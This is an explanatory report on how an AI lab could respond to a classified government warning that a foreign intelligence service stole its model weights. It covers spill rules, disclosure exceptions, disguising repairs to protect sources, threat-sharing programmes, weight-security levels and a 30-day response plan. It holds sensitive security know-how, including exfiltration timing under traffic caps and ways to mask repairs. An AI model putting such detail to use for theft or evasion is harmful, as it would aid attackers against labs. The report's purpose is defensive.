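Security officials call it a spill when classified information gets onto a computer system that the government has not approved for it, even if nobody reads the information. The order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so an entry in an ordinary company database gives access to everyone who can open that entry.

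Searching the lab's logs for a classified indicator (a technical trace of an intruder, such as an internet address) would be a spill of classified information, and so would mentioning the indicator in a repair ticket. Under the safeguarding rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who knows that classified information has been, or may have been, compromised must report it immediately. In the worked case, the security chief would have to report their own mistake to the agency that gave the briefing.

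Staff then have to find and remove every copy, including those in backups. Most people who run the affected systems have no clearance, so the security chief must ask them to delete material without saying what it is. A cleared contractor must also open an inquiry at once. If the inquiry confirms a compromise, the final report names the person responsible and any disciplinary action.

An AI agent makes a spill much worse. Suppose the security chief gives an agent the classified address and asks it to check the build servers' logs. The lab stores the request in the agent's transcript. The agent then searches for the address, and the log database records the search. If the agent divides the work among other agents, each receives a copy, and one may write the result into a ticket that the whole build team can read. Labs also have models or employees review agents' transcripts for misbehavior,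 so a reviewer without a clearance may read the request. All of this can happen within minutes, before the security chief notices the mistake.

The safeguarding rules do not mention AI agents. An agent cannot hold a clearance or sign a nondisclosure agreement, so it is sensible to treat it as part of a computer system, which may handle the information only if the government has approved it to do so. A lab's internal agents normally run on unapproved systems. At a lab where agents do much of the technical work, the security chief therefore loses the help of most agents as well as most engineers, and may have to do a search by hand that nobody there has done that way for a year.

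There are two partial ways around this. The agency could run an AI agent on its own classified network against a copy of the lab's logs, if the lab agreed to hand them over. The security chief could also give the lab's agents an unclassified request, such as listing every outside address the company's servers contacted in the past year. The chief could then print the list, which would be far shorter than the logs, and compare it with the classified address in the secure room. The request has to be broad enough that it does not reveal the warning.

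### The emergency exception

The emergency exception, in section 4.2(b) of the order, covers imminent threats to life and the defense of the homeland. The head of an agency can delegate the decision to use it, and the Department of Homeland Security has delegated it to certain employees, according to a regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The exception applies even to information that another agency has marked as needing its consent to share.

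The conditions in the safeguarding rules are strict but quick to meet:

- The official discloses the absolute minimum, to as few people as possible.
- The recipients hear which details are classified and how to protect them, and they sign a nondisclosure agreement.
- The government keeps physical custody of any classified material, except in the most extraordinary circumstances.
- The official tells the originating agency what they disclosed, to whom and why. They should do this within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days.

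In the worked case an agency could use the exception to brief the build engineer in an afternoon.

The order does not define "in defense of the homeland", so whether a theft qualifies depends largely on its circumstances. The argument for disclosure is stronger if the intruder is still inside and the lab is about to finish a more capable model, because telling the engineer could then prevent a second theft. It is stronger still if the model could help a foreign military attack power grids or hospitals. If the thief copied the weights months ago and left, there is less of an emergency, and disclosure will not recover them. The disclosure must also be necessary, and an official could refuse by arguing that the engineer can make the repair without knowing the reason.

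An agency could probably justify using the exception for a continuing theft by a foreign intelligence service. But the lab can't compel it to do so, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Only the agency can invoke the exception, so a security chief who discovers that files are leaving the network can't use it to tell people about the warning. The chief can still respond to what the lab's own monitoring shows, and call the agency about anything known only from the warning.

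### The penalties

A security chief who tells the wrong person may lose their clearance. This could be the most damaging result for the lab, because it might have nobody else the agency would warn next time. The government can also ask a court to forbid further disclosure and can claim any money the chief makes from the disclosure.

The nondisclosure agreement also lists several criminal statutes, two of which fit this case best. Section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act, covers the mishandling of national defense information, and section 798 covers the disclosure of classified information about communications intelligence, such as intercepted messages. Each carries up to ten years in prison. Section 798 applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully tells an unauthorized person, and a wish to protect the company is not a defense. A prosecutor might well decline to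 charge a security chief who told one engineer to stop a theft, but the chief could not be sure of that.

The order also provides for sanctions, ranging from a reprimand to removal, against government employees and contractors who negligently disclose classified information. The security chief in the worked case is arguably neither an employee nor a contractor of the government, but the nondisclosure agreement also includes a warning to signers about negligent handling. The agreement preserves any legal right signers have to take a complaint to Congress or an inspector general, which may help a security chief who believes an agency is mishandling the matter.

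### How many people to tell

The best reason for telling few people is that the intruder may have had help from inside. According to the warning, the intruder came in through the build system, and the people who run that system could most easily have let someone in. If the security chief briefs the build team and one of them is working for the foreign intelligence service, the service will learn that the United States has a source. It may find the source, and the intruder will have time to remove the evidence.

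Honest people also reveal secrets by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of giving the secret away in the first month, independently of the others. If two people know, the chance of a leak that month is about 2%. If the agency also briefs a build team of 60, it rises to about 46%.

The same arithmetic supports telling one more person. Adding a build engineer raises the chance of a leak from about 2% to 3%, and that engineer may know within an hour which server to examine. Without one, the security chief has to guess which repair is needed and give orders to people who understand the system better, while the intruder may still be copying files. The order addresses both concerns by directing agencies to prevent unnecessary access but also to make information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions.

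Choosing first from staff who already have clearances will usually lead an AI lab to pick the wrong person. The security chief would do better to ask the agency to brief one named engineer, chosen for their ability to make the repair, and to let the agency check that person against its own intelligence before deciding. An insider could still pass this check, because the agency's records may not include someone recruited recently. If the agency has specific reason to suspect the build team, it should refuse every name from that team and brief the outside firm's cleared investigators instead, even though they will need longer to learn how the system works.

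## How a repair can reveal the secret behind it

Suppose the agency refuses to brief anyone else at the lab. The security chief returns to the office and tells the build team to replace every password and access key that night. Executive Order 13526 defines an unauthorized disclosure as a communication or transfer of classified information, and the chief's instructions contain none. But the engineers know that the chief was out all afternoon and that nobody has asked for this before, so some of them will guess the reason.

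An agency can lose a source if someone correctly guesses how it learned of an intrusion, even if nobody leaks the secret. Employees who see the order to make a repair may guess that the lab received a warning, but this does harm mainly if the guess spreads. The intruder can see which access route was closed and may work out how the agency knew about it. It needs fewer clues than the employees because it already knows what it stole and how.

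### What an engineer can infer from an order

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the lab receives a classified warning in 1% of months. After 80% of warnings, it issues an overnight order to replace all credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in). It also issues such an order in 2% of months without a warning, perhaps because someone has lost a laptop.

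In 10,000 such months, 100 would have a warning, and 80 of those would also have an overnight order. Of the other 9,900 months, 198 would have an overnight order. An engineer who sees an order should therefore put the chance of a warning at 80 in 278, or about 29%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen one of its possible effects. If W is a warning and O is an overnight order:

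P(W given O) = P(O given W) × P(W) / [P(O given W) × P(W) + P(O given no W) × P(no W)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), or about 0.29.

The security chief has most control over the 2% rate of surprise replacements in ordinary months. If the lab raises that rate to 30%, those months bring 2,970 orders instead of 198. The engineer's estimate then falls to 80 in 3,050, or about 2.6%, not much higher than the 1% they would have started from.

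So a lab that wants to be able to act on a secret warning should start running surprise drills before it gets one, because drills that begin the week after a briefing are themselves a clue. In this example it would need three or four a year. Each would take the engineers a night, but it would also lock out any intruder relying on an old password. The drills also have to look like real responses. If every drill starts on a Tuesday morning, an order at 11 p.m. on a Sunday stands out. The security chief should decline to comment every time, because if they say "it's only a drill" after drills, people can infer that an order they won't discuss was real.

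Drills protect the secret less well when someone has a second clue. Suppose the engineer hears that the security chief visited an FBI office that afternoon, and suppose such visits are ten times as likely in a month with a warning. Even at a lab that runs the drills, the engineer's estimate of the chance that there was a warning rises to about 21%, if the two clues are otherwise unrelated.

### What the intruder can infer

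An intruder who has just stolen a model has more reason than an engineer to expect a warning. Suppose the intruder initially puts the chance of a warning at 10%. An overnight order raises that estimate to about 82% at a lab without drills and to 23% at a lab with them. Even 23% may be enough to start an internal investigation.

The intruding service also has to work out how the agency found out. It may have left traces in the lab's logs, or another victim may have noticed the same tools. Somebody may be reading its messages, or one of its own people may be talking. The repair helps the service choose between these explanations. If the lab closes an account that the service used clumsily, the service can assume that the logs gave it away. If the lab suddenly guards a server that the service has never touched and had named only in an internal plan, the service will look for an informant or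 an intercepted message, because the logs could not have revealed that plan.

The timing of a repair can be just as revealing. A repair made two days after the plan circulated casts much more suspicion on the plan's readers than one made two months later. A suspicious service can also set a trap by telling each of three groups of staff about a different way into the lab and waiting to see which one the lab closes.

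### Weighing the repair against the source

Ziring and Thomas, who were both technical directors at NSA, describe this dilemma from the agency's side in *Using Classified Intelligence to Defend Unclassified Networks*. They argue that countries such as the United States should use their secret knowledge of attackers to defend critical infrastructure and other networks, but accept that an agency may lose its access by doing so.

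American military planners call the comparison an intelligence gain/loss assessment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a repair would cut the chance of a second theft from 40% to 10% but carries a 20% chance of losing the source. The repair is worth making if the source is worth less than one and a half times as much as the next model. If the lab can disguise the repair well enough to cut the risk of losing the source to 4%, the repair is worth making even if the source is worth seven times as much as the model. Officials don't have such figures, but they can still ask how much of the danger a repair would remove and how easily the lab could disguise it. They have to ask before they brief the company, because a company that hears of a theft will want to act.

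The lab gets most of the benefit of the repair, while the agency bears most of the loss if the source disappears, so officials may be more cautious than the lab would like. A source protects nobody if the agency never lets anyone act on its reports. But the same source might reveal the next theft from another lab, and the security chief has little reason to take that into account.

Agencies do withhold information for reasons like this. Justice Department and Pentagon officials told an inspector general that some organizations hesitate to share threat information because sharing could jeopardize ongoing operations, according to CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) that the FBI had briefed one outside partner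 on a threat about five months after its discovery, though that delay may have had other causes. Five months could be long enough for the invented lab to train another model and lose that one as well.

### Giving the intruder another explanation

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Allied rules let commanders act on these messages only if the enemy could plausibly attribute the action to another source. In the Mediterranean, where decrypted messages revealed when supply ships would sail for North Africa, the British often sent an aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so that the sailors would think the aircraft had found them. The aircrew didn't need to know why they had been sent there.

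Allied commanders disagreed about how much risk to take in using Enigma decrypts. In 1943 the British Admiralty worried about an American plan to hunt the submarines that refueled other U-boats at remote points in the Atlantic, because the Germans were unlikely to think it was chance if the hunters kept turning up there. American aircraft sank several that summer. The Germans investigated and decided that Enigma was still secure, but a more skeptical investigator might have changed the ciphers.

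The lab's equivalent of the aircraft is a review of its own records that finds the intruder's traces. The review has to be real, because the engineers will read its results. It also helps if the intruder can see the review, because an intruder who notices a routine audit of the build system and then finds its account closed can blame its own carelessness. But an intruder who sees the audit coming also has time to erase its traces or copy more files, so the cover story makes the lab somewhat less secure.

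### Releasing part of the secret

An agency can also give the lab text that uncleared staff may read. A tear line is the point in a report below which the text is written for release at a lower classification or none, and the term also refers to that text. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the policy for intelligence agencies. According to passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the tear line must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and its author should write "for the broadest possible readership". ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that agencies should produce tear lines at the lowest classification that still protects those sources and methods.

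In the worked case, the text above the line might read: "An officer of the foreign service saw the lab's newest weights on an internal server in March. The officer's colleagues said they had entered through the build system." Below the line, the agency might write: "Foreign intelligence services are targeting the software build systems of AI developers. Developers should review recent access to these systems."

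The security chief could show the lower text to all 3,000 employees. But it leaves out that the theft succeeded, that it happened at this lab, and when it happened, so an engineer might reasonably put the review off until the next quarter. If the agency adds the month to make the warning more urgent, that narrows the list of people who could have been the source. The agency could make the text less revealing by sending it to fifty companies at once, but each company would then have less reason to hurry.

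Downgrading lowers the classification of the information itself. Downgrading a report from Top Secret to Secret could let more of the cleared employees read it, but the build engineers still couldn't read any of it unless the agency declassified at least part. An agency can sometimes declassify an internet address while keeping secret how it learned of the address. GAO noted in 2025 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and related agencies had planned to make this easier for indicators held on classified systems.

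The agency could hide the source of an intruder's address by mixing it into a longer public list. If the agency publishes 200 suspicious addresses and asks every AI company to check for all of them, an engineer can search the logs without learning which address came from an informant. The agency has to declassify the address first, because putting it on a longer list doesn't change its classification. This method hides much less from the intruder, who will recognize its own address. If the intruder has used the address against ten victims, any of them could have reported it. But if it has used the address against only one lab, it can infer from the list that somebody has noticed the theft there.

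### Letting a machine use the secret

Tear lines and public lists still require people at the lab to read something and act on it. A computer could instead use the secret without showing it to them. The journal that published *Using Classified Intelligence to Defend Unclassified Networks* files it under private information retrieval, one such technique, which lets someone look up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one.

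In one version, two servers hold identical tables with an entry for every internet address, marked 1 if the lab's machines have contacted it and 0 if they haven't. The agency picks a random set of addresses and asks the first server whether the number of 1s in the set is odd or even. It then asks the second server the same question about a set that differs only in the classified address, which the agency adds if it was absent and removes if it was present. The two answers differ only if the lab has contacted that address. Each server receives only a random set, so neither server's operator can identify the classified address unless the two operators compare the sets.

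The journal also files the paper under trusted computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's own administrators are not supposed to be able to read. An agency could send encrypted indicators to a chip inside the lab, which would check traffic against them. Researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial designs, so an agency might not trust one with indicators from its best source. Both techniques hide the search from the lab's staff, but if the search finds something, someone still has to make a repair that the intruder can see.

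### The defense industry pilot

In 2011 the US government tried a simpler version that relied on companies it already trusted. The Pentagon gave classified indicators to internet carriers, which used them to filter traffic for defense contractors. According to EPIC, a privacy organization, the carriers were AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, and the contractors included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The NSA supplied indicators but said it would not monitor the contractors' networks directly.

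The Department of Homeland Security's *Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot (JCSP)* (2012) explains how the filtering worked in the pilot and its successor. Besides internet addresses, the indicators included domains (such as a website's name), email headers, files and distinctive strings of text. The carrier turned each one into a signature, a piece of code that detects the indicator automatically. The carrier then used the signatures in two ways:

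- It blocked traffic to malicious domains, so that an infected machine could not reach the intruder's server through them. Engineers call this sinkholing.
- It scanned incoming email and quarantined infected messages before they reached the contractor.

In the successor program, the department tested indicators for false alarms before releasing them. It also used unclassified references for them whenever possible, a practice that resembles the wartime search for a second source.

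About halfway through the 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had produced hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions at about 20 companies, according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon and judged it less favorably. The Pentagon did not publish the study, but the Washington Post reported its findings. Of 52 incidents of malicious activity during the trial, only two were detected through NSA's data, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). NSA's signatures were initially "stale when deployed", a phrase quoted in the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. The evaluators did find that carriers could be trusted with the data and that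 companies with weaker defenses had the most to gain.

Lynn's hundreds and the study's 52 probably count different things, since an attempt that a filter blocks automatically may never count as an "incident". Two in 52 is still few, given the effort of handling classified data, unless those two were unusually serious. The staleness may have been partly deliberate, because an agency that fears for its sources will find it easiest to release indicators that intruders have already stopped using. Slow paperwork could have had the same effect. In Raw Story's *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012), Pentagon official Eric Rosenbach defended the pilot as "one additional tool" for managing risk.

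### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The government expanded the program anyway, and it became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). The Department of Homeland Security opened ECS to 16 critical infrastructure sectors in 2013 and to businesses of all sizes in 2015, according to Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016). In 2016 the department added analysis of traffic records, which can raise an alert without blocking anything.

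Few companies joined at first. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found 40 participants from three sectors: defense, energy and communications. Only two providers were operating, and the department had not added another since taking charge of the program in February 2013. Vetting a new provider could take eight months. Government analysts reviewed every indicator by hand and sent out 50 to 60 three times a week. One provider complained that some indicators were redundant, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere.

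The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018) blamed slow adoption partly on the program's "black box nature", because customers could not know what a provider had blocked or why. The written rules of the program's 2012 predecessor were slightly less strict. Providers notified a contractor when a signature raised an alert, subject to their commercial agreement and any security requirements. A customer might therefore learn that something had happened without learning enough to investigate it.

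In the worked case, blocking the intruder's domain has a serious weakness. Suppose the agency knows the domain that the intruder's program contacts from the build system. An ECS provider could block it within hours without anyone at the lab having to hear the warning. But the program would still be on the build server, and the engineers would have no reason to look for it. The intruder would notice that its program had stopped making contact, and might switch to another domain that the agency didn't know about. If the provider blocked the domain for all its customers at once, the intruder would at least have less reason to think that someone had warned this lab in particular.

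A large company could also become an "operational implementer", which receives the indicators itself and uses them only on its own network. Its cleared staff could then connect an alert to a particular server. But the company had to qualify as critical infrastructure and meet the same security requirements as a provider, including a facility clearance, which the hypothetical lab lacks. By the time of the inspector general's audit, the department had enrolled no implementers.

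A filter of this kind also has to be told what to look for. Congressional researchers pointed out in 2018 that EINSTEIN, a similar system that protects federal agencies, could block only threats that somebody had already seen and analyzed. Two years later it failed to stop the SolarWinds campaign, in which intruders tampered with a software company's build system and used its updates to reach government networks. CISA officials replied that EINSTEIN was not designed to block a new attack of that type, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (2023).

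CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) describes ECS as open to every US-based organization through AT&T, Lumen and Viasat. Its current status is unclear. CISA now labels its page on *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* as archived content that may not reflect current programs, but it does not appear to have announced a closure. An undated Lumen page, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, still offers the service.

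CISA has meanwhile put more effort into services that depend less on secrets. In its 2024 budget, it planned to start replacing EINSTEIN's email filters with commercial, unclassified services. One of these services uses government and commercial intelligence to block malicious domains. It stopped nearly 700 million connection attempts from federal agencies in its first years, according to The Record. CISA has also begun offering it to some organizations outside the federal government. An engineer can investigate an unclassified alert freely, but the service can't use an indicator that the agency is unwilling to declassify.

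## Repairs that can be ordered without giving the reason

A filter may cut off an intruder's traffic, but somebody at the lab still has to get the intruder out, which security engineers call remediation. Remediation can't undo a theft of model weights, because the thief keeps the copy. The research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting weights, found at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the best of its day. The lab can still close the way in, remove any access the intruder has kept, and better protect its next model.

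A company that receives an intrusion warning has to find the intruder, remove it, limit further loss, and measure what it took. Engineers can do much of the removing and limiting on a plain instruction such as "replace these keys by Friday". Finding the intruder and measuring the loss require an investigation, and investigators need to know where to start looking.

| Repair | What it achieves | What the people doing it must know |
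|---|---|---|
| Replace passwords and keys | Locks out an intruder who relies on stolen ones | Which accounts, and by when |
| Rebuild machines | Removes programs the intruder has hidden | Which machines, and which software copies are clean |
| Cut access lists | Leaves fewer accounts worth stealing | The new limit |
| Cap outgoing traffic | Slows the copying of the next model | The cap and any exceptions |
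| Find the systems the intruder entered | Shows what to rebuild | An indicator, a time window or a pattern of behavior |
| Measure what the intruder took | Shows which models and code the thief has | Which systems the intruder entered, and when |

The security chief in the worked case can order the key rotations, rebuilds, access cuts and traffic caps without mentioning the briefing, but secrecy hinders the two investigations most.

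### Repairs that need little explanation

Replacing credentials is a standard early step. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal civilian agencies, include changing administrators' passwords and replacing the private keys that programs use. At an AI lab in 2026, programs and AI agents probably hold far more credentials than people do, so an order covering only employees' passwords would miss most of them.

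A build system usually holds its own keys because it has to install software on other machines. If the engineers replace those keys while the intruder still controls the build machines, the intruder can read the new ones, so the engineers should rebuild the machines first.

Rebuilding a machine means erasing it and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. RAND recommends keeping a read-only "gold image" of all software that protects the weights and frequently comparing running systems against it. An engineer can run these comparisons without being told about a theft, since any mismatch needs investigating. But if the intruder altered the build system before the lab made its gold image, the image may contain the intruder's code, and every comparison will pass. Engineers can check for this by building the same source code on two sets of machines that share nothing and confirming that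 the results are identical. This takes some preparation because many programs come out slightly different each time they are built, for example because the build records the time of day.

The current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes a more drastic step. The victim may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine if a highly sophisticated intruder's full methods remain unknown. That could well apply to the worked case, but the chief would have to give the finance department a very good reason for the replacement.

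Managers cut access lists fairly often, so an order to cut one needs less explanation. At the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's limits apply to people, and a lab today would also have to count the AI agents those people run.

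The intruder in the worked case is a foreign intelligence service, so the lab would need level four or five to stop it. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level five and that some of the work needed to do so might take years. A month of repairs can make the next theft harder, but it won't stop a leading intelligence service that makes the lab a top priority.

Some of these protections make a secret repair harder. At level three, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the rule cannot be bypassed. At level four, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait, for at least 24 hours in RAND's example, so that others have time to object. These rules stop a malicious insider from acting alone, but they also apply to the security chief. The second approver has to judge the change without knowing what prompted it, so the chief should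 propose changes that a careful engineer would approve anyway.

Other protections are easy to add quietly because labs normally hide them from staff. A honeypot is a decoy that sends an alert if someone opens it, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Under RAND's recommendations, most employees wouldn't know which decoys exist, so nobody would expect an announcement when the security team adds one. RAND acknowledges that many experts think honeypots don't work, but a decoy is cheap enough that the chief might try one anyway.

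### What a traffic cap can do

Weights are large files, so a cap on outgoing traffic makes them slow to steal. The time needed to copy them is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection.

Suppose the lab's next model fills 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it out would take about 44 hours, so an intruder who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon, before most staff came back to work. A cap of 5 megabits per second would stretch that to about 37 days, giving the lab five more weeks to notice the copying.

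However, a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND advises labs to assume that thieves will take a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, since such copies still work fairly well. If the lab stores 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, and stealing it would take about nine days instead of 37. Many leading models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word. RAND thinks that even 25% of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Under the cap, a thief could take a quarter of the compressed copy in about 56 hours.

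RAND suggests much tighter limits. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, outbound data would total less than 1% of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that averages about 5 kilobits per second, a thousandth of the cap in the example. At level four, hardware would limit all connections combined to perhaps 5% a year.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right must depend partly on how many machines share a limit. For this model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 800 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. That might be enough for one server, but it would be far too little for a data center that answers millions of people.

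The example also assumes that the copy leaves over the capped connection. An employee working for the intruder could carry out 2 terabytes on a pocket-sized drive. If the lab rents its computers from a cloud provider, an intruder might copy the weights to another customer's storage there without using the lab's connection.

A cap barely protects small files. The build system handles the lab's source code, which contains many of its training methods, and an intruder could copy out a gigabyte of it in 27 minutes at 5 megabits per second. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider such methods much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. That makes research less productive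 and would be hard to introduce in a month without saying why.

### Why the search should come before the repairs

Intruders often keep several hidden ways back into a network. If the victim misses one, the intruder can return to machines the engineers have already cleaned. CISA therefore tells responders to account for all these routes before removing anything. An intruder who notices a half-finished cleanup may also change methods, which makes the remaining routes harder to find.

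The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) recommends the same order in its summary of an advisory from five countries' cyber agencies. Victims should first collect logs and other evidence, then make repairs without alerting the intruder, and then consider hiring an outside firm. According to the advisory, as quoted by TechTarget, hasty fixes can alter short-lived evidence and prompt the intruder to hide its tracks or do more damage.

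Repairs that can be ordered with little explanation therefore work best after an investigation, which requires the most explanation. Software for planning an intruder's removal also depends on that investigation. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a web application for this purpose. According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* page, a defender enters the techniques the intruder used and receives a list of recommended countermeasures. The chief in the worked case knows only that the intruder came through the build system, and is not allowed to enter even that on a public website.

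A lab that can't find the intruder could instead spend the money and time to rebuild every machine the intruder might have reached. Rebuilding a few dozen build servers might take a busy week, but rebuilding every machine with a route to the weights could stop training for much longer. Even then, the intruder might get back in through an account at an outside supplier that nobody checked.

### Looking for independent evidence

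The chief's best option is to have the lab find the intruder on its own, through independent evidence, meaning evidence from the company's own records that would justify a repair without the warning. To look for it, the chief can order a hunt, which is a search for intruders that starts without an alarm. CISA includes hunts among the ordinary ways an incident response begins, so ordering one is not strange in itself.

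The chief also has public reasons for a hunt. NSA said on December 8 that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' models, and the SolarWinds intruders had shown years earlier what someone can do with a build system. A well-run lab might order a hunt for those reasons even without a classified warning. The chief should still agree on the scope with the agency before leaving the briefing, because where the lab looks could reveal classified information.

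The hunters may not need the intruder's internet address. Intruders change addresses often, so CISA advises defenders to look for patterns of behavior where they can. Public catalogs describe many of these patterns. CISA's examples include misuse of the tools that install software on other machines, and repeated contact with outside addresses by machines that should have no internet access. Either pattern could expose an intruder in a build system.

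The hunters' instructions contain nothing classified, so the lab's AI agents can help. If the build system writes 10 million lines of logs a day, it writes 3.65 billion a year, far more than people can read. Filtering software has long helped with this, but agents can also follow up odd entries that a fixed filter would ignore. Both would have less to search if the agency could disclose the week of the theft, even if it disclosed nothing else. The hunters could then start with 70 million lines.

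Suppose they find that a build server has been sending data to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m. every night. Executive Order 13526 allows the government to classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and the logs belong to the lab. The chief can therefore show the finding to every engineer who needs it.

A hunt can fail because the records are gone. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete or alter logs, and many companies delete old ones to save space. RAND recommends keeping records of sensitive actions in a system where people can add entries but not edit them. At level four, the lab would enforce this in hardware, for instance by sending the records over one-way links to a separate network. The lab has to install such a system before the theft. If it installs one afterward, at best the hunters will find a suspicious gap in the older logs.

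The scope of the hunt is also a problem. If the hunters examine only the build system, and start the day after the chief's briefing, they may well guess what the briefing was about. A hunt across every system that can reach the weights reveals less but leaves fewer people to search each one. If ten hunters are split across five systems, only two may be searching the compromised one. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can cause a victim to underestimate an incident, which may then continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked.

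The hardest result to handle is a hunt that finds nothing. Suppose the chief, who heard the officials say "probably", puts the chance of an intrusion at 70%, while an engineer who has only read the news puts it at 5%. Suppose also that the hunt would detect a real intrusion 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, an empty hunt should lower the chief's estimate to about 48% and the engineer's to about 2%. The engineer will reasonably want to get back to work, and the chief can't explain why the hunt should continue.

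### Why ordinary response teams keep secrets too

Engineers who have responded to a break-in won't find secrecy unusual. CISA advises teams to store incident data where only the responders can reach it, and to telephone the users of compromised machines because the intruder may be reading email. It also warns against sending samples of the intruder's software to public analysis services, because doing so could tip off the intruder. Nelson and colleagues would let only authorized staff see incident records, partly because the records may describe weaknesses the company hasn't fixed or name employees who did something wrong.

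"I can't discuss that yet" is therefore a normal answer during an incident. This helps the chief once the hunt has found something and the lab has declared an incident, but much less before then, when the engineers have no reason to suspect one.

In an ordinary incident, the lead investigator can usually see all the evidence the company has, but in the worked case the lead investigator doesn't know about the warning. Under CISA's playbooks, a response can start with a report from an intelligence agency, and federal agencies should arrange classified communications in advance. But each agency has to define its own methods for handling classified information, and a private lab with no secure room has very little to start from in defining its own.

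### The worked case over 30 days

Suppose Day 1 is a Monday, and the lab will finish training its next model in six weeks. The agency still refuses to brief anyone else, but it has approved a broad hunt and lets the chief tell the chief executive that the meeting concerned the lab's own security. The table shows the plan if the hunt succeeds.

| Days | Who acts | What they do | What they hear |
|---|---|---|---|
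| 1 | Logging team | Keep all logs for a year, in storage that nobody can edit | The lab is extending its log retention |
| 2–4 | Chief executive | Approve the hunt and an outside firm | The chief had a meeting about the lab's security and can't say more |
| 2–10 | Storage team | Prepare new servers for the next model, with a short access list and a traffic cap | New models will get stricter protection |
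| 5–14 | Outside firm and the lab's security team | Search every system that can reach the weights | Foreign services are publicly known to be targeting AI labs |
| 12–19 | Head of the build team and 15 engineers | Trace the intruder's routes and plan its removal | Everything the hunters found |
| 20–21 | The same engineers | Rebuild the build system, then replace all keys | The removal plan |
| 22–30 | Hunters and lawyers | Watch for the intruder's return, measure the loss, notify whoever the law requires | What the lab's records show |

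The logs come first because nobody can recover a deleted log and keeping logs for longer is unlikely to alarm anyone. The servers for the new model come next because the intruder has never used them, so it sees no change to the machines it knows.

The first obstacle is the software for these servers, which may contain the intruder's code if it comes from the existing build system. The storage team will ask why they can't use the same build system as everyone else. The chief can answer with a general rule that servers holding new models may run only software that two separate sets of machines have built identically. The rule is sensible for any lab, but the engineers might need several weeks to make it work, and they have less than six. They may ask for an exemption, and the chief will have to refuse without giving the best reason.

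On Day 12 the hunters find the nightly traffic from the build server. The chief takes a printout to government premises, where officials can compare the outside address with what they know. If it matches, the chief has confirmation but can't share it. If it doesn't match, the lab may have two intruders. The hunters believe they have solved the case, and the chief has to persuade them to keep searching just as thoroughly.

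The lab must also decide how long to watch the intruder before removing it. Watching could reveal more of its routes, and the agency might welcome the delay if it wants the removal to look like it came from an ordinary investigation. But Nelson and colleagues warn that an intruder under observation can gain further access or compromise other systems, and they advise responders to consult the legal department before deliberately letting it continue. In the worked case, the lab's lawyers would have to give that advice without hearing what the agency knows. A week is probably a reasonable compromise, provided the engineers are ready to disconnect the build system immediately if large files start to leave.

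The engineers remove the intruder over one weekend, so that the intruder has little time to react to a partial repair. Because the training machines take software from the build system, the chief executive has to approve a pause in training. The hunters' evidence makes this a fairly easy decision, and the chief executive can make it without hearing the warning. The engineers disconnect the old build machines, start the rebuilt ones and replace the keys last.

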